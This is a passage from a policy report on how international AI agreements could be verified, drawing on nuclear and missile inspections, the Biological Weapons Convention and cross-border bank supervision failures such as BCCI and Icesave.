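The calculation assumes that a country acts whenever it catches its rival cheating, which sceptics of arms control doubt. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents over violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government acted on only half the cheating it found, early detection at 80% would be worth no more than late detection, and the threshold would rise from 29% to 55%.

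This worry has some historical support. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how signatories broke the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. One Japanese cruiser was 20% bigger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those it knew or suspected.

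The example also leaves out false alarms. A mistaken accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and inspectors who try harder to catch every violation may make more false accusations. The example gives both countries the same payoffs, although a country that is ahead in AI and one that is behind have different things to lose.

The countries in the example choose only once. Real governments deal with each other for years and can punish cheating later, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of punishment helps less if a short lead in AI could give one country a lasting advantage, because the other might never be able to retaliate.

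### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) agree that with enough monitoring "there is no need for trust". They explain that countries still limit the monitoring they accept because inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own country in a conflict.

An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no level of inspection will work.

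In the running example, suppose the inspectors learn enough about their host's methods to help their own developers. Their country's payoff for racing against a restrained rival might then rise from 3 to 5, giving the country a reason to cheat when it had none before the inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq before the American-led invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow his regime. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Saddam's palaces were among the places inspectors wanted to see. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

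Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. British officials worried that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if the French saw how small those stocks were. A government might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out if its AI companies were further behind than its rivals believed.

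How much distrust hinders cooperation depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are big and hard to mistake for civilian goods. AI resembles both, because data centres are large enough to spot from outside, but a model's weights are easy to copy and the same model can serve hospitals and armies. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. A limit on building data centres should therefore be easier to check safely than a limit on what companies do inside them.

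One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that countries can design inspections that reveal less. They themselves give the example of a sensor that American negotiators devised for a 1987 missile treaty. It could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without exposing the details of permitted ones. Designers of technical checks on AI have a similar aim.

A neutral inspector could also report only whether a country had complied, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies could not infiltrate it. Better satellites and other sensors let a country check more from outside the other's territory.

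Governments may also exaggerate the danger of inspections. During the missile talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Offering a less revealing inspection is a good way to test such objections, because a government with a real security concern has reason to accept it.

Even countries that expect to be deceived sometimes agree to close inspection. In a later book, Vaynman finds that they may take this risk when political change in one of them, such as a new leader, makes its intentions less certain. A country that refuses inspection today may therefore accept it later.

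### When compliance proves little

Countries keep most of their international agreements, often without any threat of punishment. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school take this as good news. They think that governments rarely set out to cheat, and that most violations happen because the rules are unclear, circumstances have changed, or governments lack the means to comply. They recommend talks, openness and practical help.

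Downs and colleagues reply that countries may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. The need for enforcement depends on an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because it gives countries little reason to cheat.

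In a model of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs, but the pattern arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as cuts deepen.

Their historical evidence is more open to dispute. They cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Gan counts the same treaty among the hard-won agreements between rivals. Nobody can observe what countries would have done without a treaty, so any estimate of how much more it required of them is partly a guess.

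Cooperation on AI testing fits the warning about shallow agreements quite well. Britain's testers had early access to American models for years, until the White House wanted to test new ones first. Those years showed only that the United States would share models when it saw no strong reason not to.

The managerial school has a good answer to the problem of weak regulators. In the running example, there is a 37% chance that the rival will fail to restrain its companies. A sincere government whose regulator can't do the job accounts for 27 of those percentage points, and a government that never meant to keep its word accounts for only 10. Most violations would therefore embarrass the government responsible, which might welcome a warning and technical help. Responding to every violation by racing would end agreements that could have been repaired.

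A dishonest government can also blame its regulator. One way to tell it from an honest one is to see whether it fixes the problem once told, but that takes time, and Gan's model suggests time may be short.

Downs and colleagues accept that countries can sometimes cooperate deeply without much enforcement if something reduces their incentive to cheat. They say new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A frightening AI accident might reduce that incentive by convincing governments that racing is worth less than they thought, but governments can't plan on an accident.

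Governments can choose rules that are simple to check and costly to break. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Regulators then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, and almost every owner complied even though the tanks were expensive.

The managerial school attributes compliance to the visibility of the equipment. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered, since ports couldn't punish violations they couldn't see. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule about chips or data centres, backed by the power to cut off their supply, rather than a promise about how carefully a company trains its models.

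## How did arms control work between states that distrusted each other?

For half a century, nuclear inspectors have checked whether what a country's regulator says is true, and a suspicious government might want someone to do the same for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the United Nations system, does this in most of the world. The United States and Russia sent inspectors to each other's missile bases rather than leave the counting of their weapons to a third party.

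### Treating a regulator's accounts as claims

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material. Each country must have a national authority that keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's model agreement from the early 1970s requires inspectors to verify that authority's findings with their own measurements, while taking "due account" of how effective the national system is. Inspectors can therefore do less checking in a country with a competent regulator, but they must still check.

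A national regulator mostly guards against thieves, such as a worker who smuggles plutonium out of a plant. The IAEA must also consider that the thief could be the regulator's own government. Because its methods allow for a regulator that isn't independent, the IAEA doesn't need to judge the regulator's independence before starting work.

The authority first declares the design of each plant, the material inside, and every receipt and shipment. According to an IAEA guide for governments, these declarations are the basis of the agency's verification. Inspectors then check whether the amounts add up. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg at the next stocktaking. If the plant's staff find 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The inspectors also check the staff's figure by choosing containers at random, weighing them, measuring their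 radiation and sending some samples for laboratory analysis.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to track what happens between visits. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. According to the IAEA, its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The agency has a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

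No inspector can account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA had to decide how large a loss it wanted to be able to detect. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the thresholds that an advisory group of technical experts proposed in 1977. A "significant quantity" is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The experts also proposed how soon inspectors should detect such a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how many false alarms were tolerable. For plutonium ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect a loss within about a month.

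This system works less well at big plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The measurement error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone can't show whether enough for a bomb is missing. Inspectors at such a plant have to depend much more on cameras, seals and their own presence. Critics also think the official quantities are too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a Washington research group, adds that the IAEA judges its own performance more by whether a significant quantity is missing over the year than by how quickly inspectors would have noticed.

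### What the accounts left out

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium where it was supposed to be. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They discovered a secret programme that employed thousands of people to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not routinely visited because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. When one team tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

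According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's task is to verify that government reports are both correct and complete. Before 1991, its routine inspections mostly checked whether the reports were correct. It could ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden plant, and it would have needed some idea of where to look.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main remedy. A country that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places on 24 hours' notice, and other buildings at a site they are already inspecting on as little as two hours' notice. They can also collect dust from surfaces, because a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that stopped years ago. The protocol is voluntary,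 but more than 130 countries have one in force.

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but the agency can't punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits and closer inspection in return for relief from the sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the deal, which it thought too weak, and brought back sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran then began to drop its commitments. Inspections can only help to hold a deal together if other governments reward compliance as well as punish violations.

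North Korea is a better example of successful detection. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that samples of the country's plutonium and waste did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. They asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA took the case to the Security Council in 1993. Years of negotiation followed, and a deal froze plutonium production for a while, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

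### When one inspectorate has to work with another

In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both worked on enriching uranium outside international inspection, and each worried that the other wanted a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows inspectors from both countries' nuclear organisations, sending each inspector to plants in the other country.

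This gives the inspectors a reason to look hard and lets each country see firsthand how well the other's authority keeps its accounts. The arrangement does little to reassure anyone else, because the two governments could agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA therefore signed an agreement with both countries and ABACC in December 1991. The two agencies try not to duplicate each other's work, but each must reach its own conclusions.

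Brazil and Argentina had begun to make peace before ABACC existed, so its success is better evidence that mutual inspection can preserve a reconciliation than that it can start one. Some secrecy also remained. In 2004 Brazil kept its new centrifuges behind screens to protect their design, and the IAEA settled for seeing the pipes and equipment around them.

Western Europe already had its own nuclear inspectors, but outsiders suspected them of being too friendly to the states they inspected. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began inspecting its members' civilian nuclear material around 1960. Its inspectors belonged to the European Commission, which also had a duty to promote nuclear energy. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated, West Germany and other members wanted the IAEA to rely on Euratom's inspections. The Soviet Union and others objected that this would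 let Europeans inspect themselves.

A 1973 compromise let the IAEA verify Euratom's findings, often by observing Euratom inspectors at work, and still take its own measurements. The two organisations then argued for years about how much observing was enough, because Euratom resented the duplication and the IAEA had to defend its conclusions to countries that had no reason to believe a European inspectorate.

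The IAEA and Euratom settled most of this in 1992 with the New Partnership Approach. They would plan inspections together, share equipment, laboratories and training, and where possible send one person to do each job instead of two. Each would still draw its own conclusions, so the IAEA could rely on Euratom's labour without relying on its judgement. Although Euratom had been inspecting for three decades by then, this arrangement is closer to two regulators testing together than to one accepting the other's results.

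An IAEA (2014) document on adapting safeguards to each country describes the same division. The agency consults the national or regional authority about how to inspect, but checking nuclear material accounts in the field remains central to its work.

### Counting missiles

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each country would check the other's compliance through on-site inspections, which the United States had been proposing for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The treaty gave the United States the right to inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East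 Germany, and the Soviet Union the right to inspect 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe.

Inspectors first checked each side's list of missiles, then watched crews blow them up, burn them or cut them in half. For the first three years, each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and both used all 60. By early American estimates, inspecting the Soviets and escorting their inspectors would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

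The hardest problem was telling a banned missile from a permitted one. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked much like it from outside. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that this was why the Americans wanted inspectors at the plant permanently. The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, where they watched the gates day and night.

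At Soviet bases, inspectors measured neutron radiation to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the neutrons coming through the sides of their canisters formed different patterns. In 1989 an American team measured both types to get reference readings, which the Soviet escorts confirmed. If a later reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings. They learned little else about the SS-25 from the readings.

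The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). The right to inspect ended on schedule ten years later, and each side could then monitor compliance only with satellites and other intelligence.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, later said he believed Russia had cheated by combining two kinds of legal test to develop the missile. By his account, Russia first tested it beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it at less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of putting launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles.

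By the American account, a combination of tests broke the treaty, so inspectors at missile factories might not have settled the matter. American intelligence detected the violation before the missile entered service, but Washington did not announce economic measures and research on its own missile until December 2017, after Russia had deployed the weapon. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. By then neither government valued the limits as much as it had in 1987, partly because China had many such missiles and no treaty restricting them.

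### New START, with and without inspectors

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each country declared its totals twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified the other when it moved them. The treaty barred both countries from interfering with the satellites that checked these reports or hiding weapons from them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the Votkinsk plant so that the Americans had time to look.

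Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so each country needed inspectors at the other's bases. The host declared how many warheads were on every missile at the base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

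Each side could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. If one Russian missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, and Russia could not predict which missiles the inspectors would pick, the chance of ten random picks all missing the cheating would have been 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. American inspectors would therefore have had a 65% chance of catching it within a year and an 88% chance within two. If only one missile in a hundred had carried extra warheads, they would have had about a 10% chance each year. Ten inspections a year could deter large-scale cheating, but inspectors could easily miss a handful of extra warheads.

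New START's verification system ran smoothly for a decade. In 2011 both countries carried out all 18 inspections that the treaty allowed each of them per year. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) lists totals of 328 inspections, 25,449 notifications and 42 data exchanges up to February 2023.

Nearly all of those inspections took place before March 2020, when the two countries stopped them because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States asked to resume, and Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. Russia argued that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States denied this. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the Russian foreign ministry cited American hostility over Ukraine and elsewhere. Russia stopped sending data but promised to stay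 within the limits. The United States withheld its own data in return.

Without inspections or declarations, the Americans had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

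Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was of 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so moving just a few missiles in or out of service could have put it over. The State Department did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security, and it acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. Without them, the United States mainly lost the ability to settle small doubts, which also deprived Russia of the chance to prove it was keeping its promise.

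New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The US government wanted a new agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, saying that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

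On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, complained in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that by December the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

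Any new treaty may have to work without on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon. It suggests that countries could instead cooperate to make their missile launchers and bombers easier to count from space. That could preserve limits on launchers, but it would be much less useful for verifying a limit on the warheads inside the missiles.

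The Federation also describes how hard it has become to keep arms control separate from other disputes. Russia ended inspections over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Neither reason concerned the quality of inspections. AI talks would face the same danger, especially since advanced chips are already part of the trade dispute.

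### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors to check that countries comply. It bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

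The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials were suspicious, but they had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

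Defectors, the first of them in 1989, supplied the best evidence of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American leaders pressed Gorbachev about it in private, and teams from both countries visited some of the laboratories in 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. He agreed to further visits, but they stopped within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

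From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed that year.

Biological weapons programs are hard to inspect. The same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and grow more from a small sample afterwards. Governments left inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly for this reason, so the Soviet case can't prove that inspection would have worked. But a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to keep claiming that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak there.

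Chemical plants also have both civilian and military uses, and countries have accepted inspections of them. Wasil and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers 193 countries and allows a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, which the host can't refuse. No government has ever requested one, so this power is largely untested. Syria joined the convention and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors exposed much of what it did, but Russia shielded it from serious punishment by the Security Council.

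### Failing to notice and failing to act

The two kinds of failure need different remedies, and better inspection can fix only one of them.

| Case | Did others detect it in time? | Did they respond effectively? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | No | Yes, but only after a war |
| North Korea's plutonium | Yes, from samples | No |
| Iran's secret nuclear work | Late, through an exile group | For some years, until the US left the deal |
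| Russia's banned cruise missile | Yes, before deployment | No |
| Russia's halt to New START checks | Yes, since Russia announced it | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Partly, after the defections |

Iraq hid its nuclear work from inspectors who visited only the sites it declared, and the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme when there were no inspections at all. The remedy was to let inspectors look elsewhere, which the Additional Protocol made easier. Wider inspections would not have helped with Russia's missile or North Korea's plutonium, because other governments already knew enough to act but disagreed about what to do or had no good options.

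Countries had especially poor options for punishing violations of two-country treaties. The only certain penalty was withdrawal, which also freed the violator from its obligations. Withdrawal hurts the violator only if the other country can quickly build what the treaty banned. In 2014, when Washington accused Moscow of violating the INF Treaty, the United States had no missile of the banned type under development. A country that agreed to hold back on AI would likewise need to keep staff and chips ready to resume work if it wanted its threat to withdraw to be believable.

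### How far AI resembles a missile

Nuclear inspectors could count weapons because a warhead can't be in two places at once, and a missile cut in half stays destroyed. But model weights are so easy to copy that no inspector could be sure a company had deleted every copy.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. But the number of chips in a building shows how much computing a company could do, not what the computing is for, since the same chips might train a banned model or run a permitted chatbot.

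American inspectors checked for SS-20 missiles inside closed canisters by measuring the neutrons that came through. Data centres pose a similar problem. From outside, other governments can learn roughly how much electricity and computing a data centre has, but they can't reliably learn the details of the work inside. Harack and colleagues think special hardware inside data centres could change this within a few years, given serious effort.

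The nuclear thresholds also stayed useful for a long time. The IAEA still uses 8 kg as its significant quantity for plutonium, nearly half a century after experts proposed it, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The EU's computing threshold for AI will become outdated much faster, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing. Russia's missile tests suggest another way around such a limit. If the rule covered each training run separately, a developer might reach a forbidden ability through several permitted runs.

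AI resembles arms control more closely in the number of sites to inspect, at least for now. INF inspectors had 161 sites to cover in total, and the data centres that can train a frontier model are also few and hard to hide. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have a number of sites closer to the IAEA's 1,300, and a small data centre would be easier to leave off a declaration, as Iraq did with some of its buildings. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors for its sites, while the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect.

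How countries can verify a promise depends heavily on what they promise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that someone could check. A limit on chips or computing already contains a number, so inspectors could start from what a country declared and look for anything it left out. A promise not to develop dangerous AI would be more like the ban on biological weapons, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a laboratory's work.

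## What happened when financial supervisors relied on one another?

Unlike arms inspectors, who assume that a government may be lying about its weapons, bank supervisors long assumed that their foreign colleagues were doing their jobs. An international bank has a home supervisor in the country where it is based and a host supervisor in each other country where it does business. Host supervisors have often relied on the home supervisor's checks instead of doing their own, and several bank failures show the risk of doing so.

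### Dividing up the work

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks that day and were due dollars in New York, where it was still morning when Herstatt closed, but the dollars never came. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* notes that Herstatt had kept fraudulent books and that its foreign creditors did not recover everything they were owed.

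Later that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In September 1975 it issued its first guidelines on who should supervise a bank's operations abroad, the *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, better known as the Concordat. Because Herstatt had done most of its business in Germany, the Concordat was meant more to prevent another failure than to fix what had gone wrong in that one.

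The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the Concordat with a fuller version. It divides supervision according to whether a bank operates abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is an office of the parent bank, so it can't be solvent if the parent is not. A subsidiary is a separate company owned by the parent but incorporated in the host country.

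| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that it owns more than it owes? | Mainly the home supervisor | Both supervisors |
| Who checks that it has cash to pay its debts on time? | Mainly the host supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor |

The home supervisor must also examine the bank's worldwide business as a whole, a practice called consolidated supervision. Otherwise a bank could hide losses in whichever country supervised it least closely.

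The 1983 Basel Concordat recommended that host countries discourage or forbid foreign banks whose home supervision was inadequate. But its principles were not binding, and it did not explain how a host country should judge a foreign supervisor.

### The bank that nobody supervised

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was legally based in two places but did little business in either. A British minister told Parliament that the bank had spread to more than 60 countries (Hansard, 1992). One of its two main companies had 47 branches in 13 countries, and the other had 63 branches in 28.

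*The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on BCCI, describes how each supervisor left oversight of the bank to others. BCCI was legally based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked in London. Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole because most of the group's business was elsewhere. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by not regulating them. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and so as the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Caymans. BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors.

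John Heimann was New York's chief bank regulator in the mid-1970s when a young man with little money of his own applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann stopped the application after finding that BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts. BCCI later entered the United States by secretly buying banks through front men, and a host regulator's right to refuse a bank is of little use if the regulator doesn't know who the buyer is.

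Supervisors also withheld information from one another. In the spring of 1990, the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI had large losses and that there was evidence of fraud. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI going with money from the government of Abu Dhabi, BCCI's main shareholder. According to the Senate report, the Bank of England also withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had requested, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators could not reach them.

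Supervisors finally closed BCCI on 5 July 1991. The Senate report gives most of the credit to Robert Morgenthau, a Manhattan prosecutor who was conducting a criminal investigation of the bank, and very little to the supervisors.

A British inquiry led by the judge Thomas Bingham was less critical of the Bank of England. It faulted the Bank for not following up warnings but found no bad faith or cover-up, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1992). Even without bad faith, the Bank had a reason to keep quiet, because rumours could have started a run on a bank with a million depositors. An AI regulator that discovered a dangerous flaw in a popular model could face a similar choice, because a warning to foreign colleagues might leak to people who would exploit the flaw.

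### A right to refuse

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into four standards:

1. A home authority should be capable of supervising the whole of an international bank.
2. Both the home and the host authority should consent before a bank opens in a new country.
3. Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
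4. A host that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The host was now supposed to assess the home authority's legal powers, its practices and its record in past dealings. If the authority fell short and was not working to improve, the host should refuse the bank or supervise the local operation itself. In principle, this put the burden of proof on the home supervisor.

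*Basle Committee minimum standards*, a 1992 law article, argued that the new standards did little to improve matters because they were hard to apply and left gaps that banks could use. The Basel Committee soon had to look at the obstacles again. According to its own history, supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed its 1996 report on cross-border supervision.

A small host may lack the staff to assess every foreign authority, so it relies on someone else's judgment. Guernsey did this in 2006, when it licensed a subsidiary of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. Promontory Financial Group (2009), a consultancy that Guernsey's regulator hired to review its conduct, wrote that Guernsey had followed normal practice in accepting Iceland's supervisor as competent, because other major authorities had accepted it. If the others had reasoned the same way, the number of countries accepting Iceland's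 supervisor would have been weak evidence of its competence.

### Icesave

Iceland is not in the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to it. Under the market's rules, a bank with a licence from one member could open branches in all the others without their permission. Britain and the Netherlands had therefore given up the right to refuse entry that the 1992 standards recommended, at least for banks from other member countries.

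In October 2006, Landsbanki used this freedom to open a British branch, which offered online savings accounts under the name Icesave. Worried British customers withdrew money in a run from February to April 2008. On 29 May, just after the run, Landsbanki also began taking deposits in the Netherlands. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) gives these dates.

By October, Landsbanki's British branch held about £4.5 billion of ordinary savers' money. *The Turner Review*, the British regulator's study of the financial crisis, explains that the regulator had only limited powers over the branch's local liquidity. Iceland was responsible for judging whether the bank itself was sound.

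The Icesave websites stopped working on 6 October 2008, and Landsbanki collapsed the next day. By the following March, banks that had made up 93% of Iceland's commercial banking sector had failed. Iceland's deposit guarantee fund was supposed to pay each saver up to €20,887, but Icelandic law required it to hold only 1% of the deposits it guaranteed, and it had nowhere near enough to pay. The Icelandic government moved domestic deposits into a new bank, where Icelanders could still use them, and left depositors at the foreign branches with the old one.

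Britain instead compensated its retail savers in full, and the Netherlands paid up to €100,000 per depositor. In referendums in 2010 and 2011, Icelandic voters rejected deals to repay the two governments.

Most of the money eventually came back from Landsbanki's remaining assets. Britain paid out £4.5 billion and had recovered £4.6 billion by January 2016, partly through litigation, according to HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016). The Dutch recovered about €1.43 billion, but without interest, according to DutchNews' *Finance ministry sells Landsbanki debt to clear Icesave loan* (2014). Iceland had passed an emergency law that put depositors ahead of the bank's other creditors, so bondholders bore much of the final loss. The host governments had to find the money during a financial crisis and then wait years without knowing how much they would recover.

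The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland follows the single market's rules, took the country to court. With the European Commission's support, it argued that the EU's deposit guarantee directive obliged Iceland to ensure that savers got their minimum compensation. Iceland replied that it only had to set up a guarantee scheme and supervise it, and that a duty to pay out of public funds could turn a banking crisis into a national bankruptcy. Britain and the Netherlands supported the Authority's reading of the directive, while Norway and Liechtenstein rejected the view that the state automatically had to pay.

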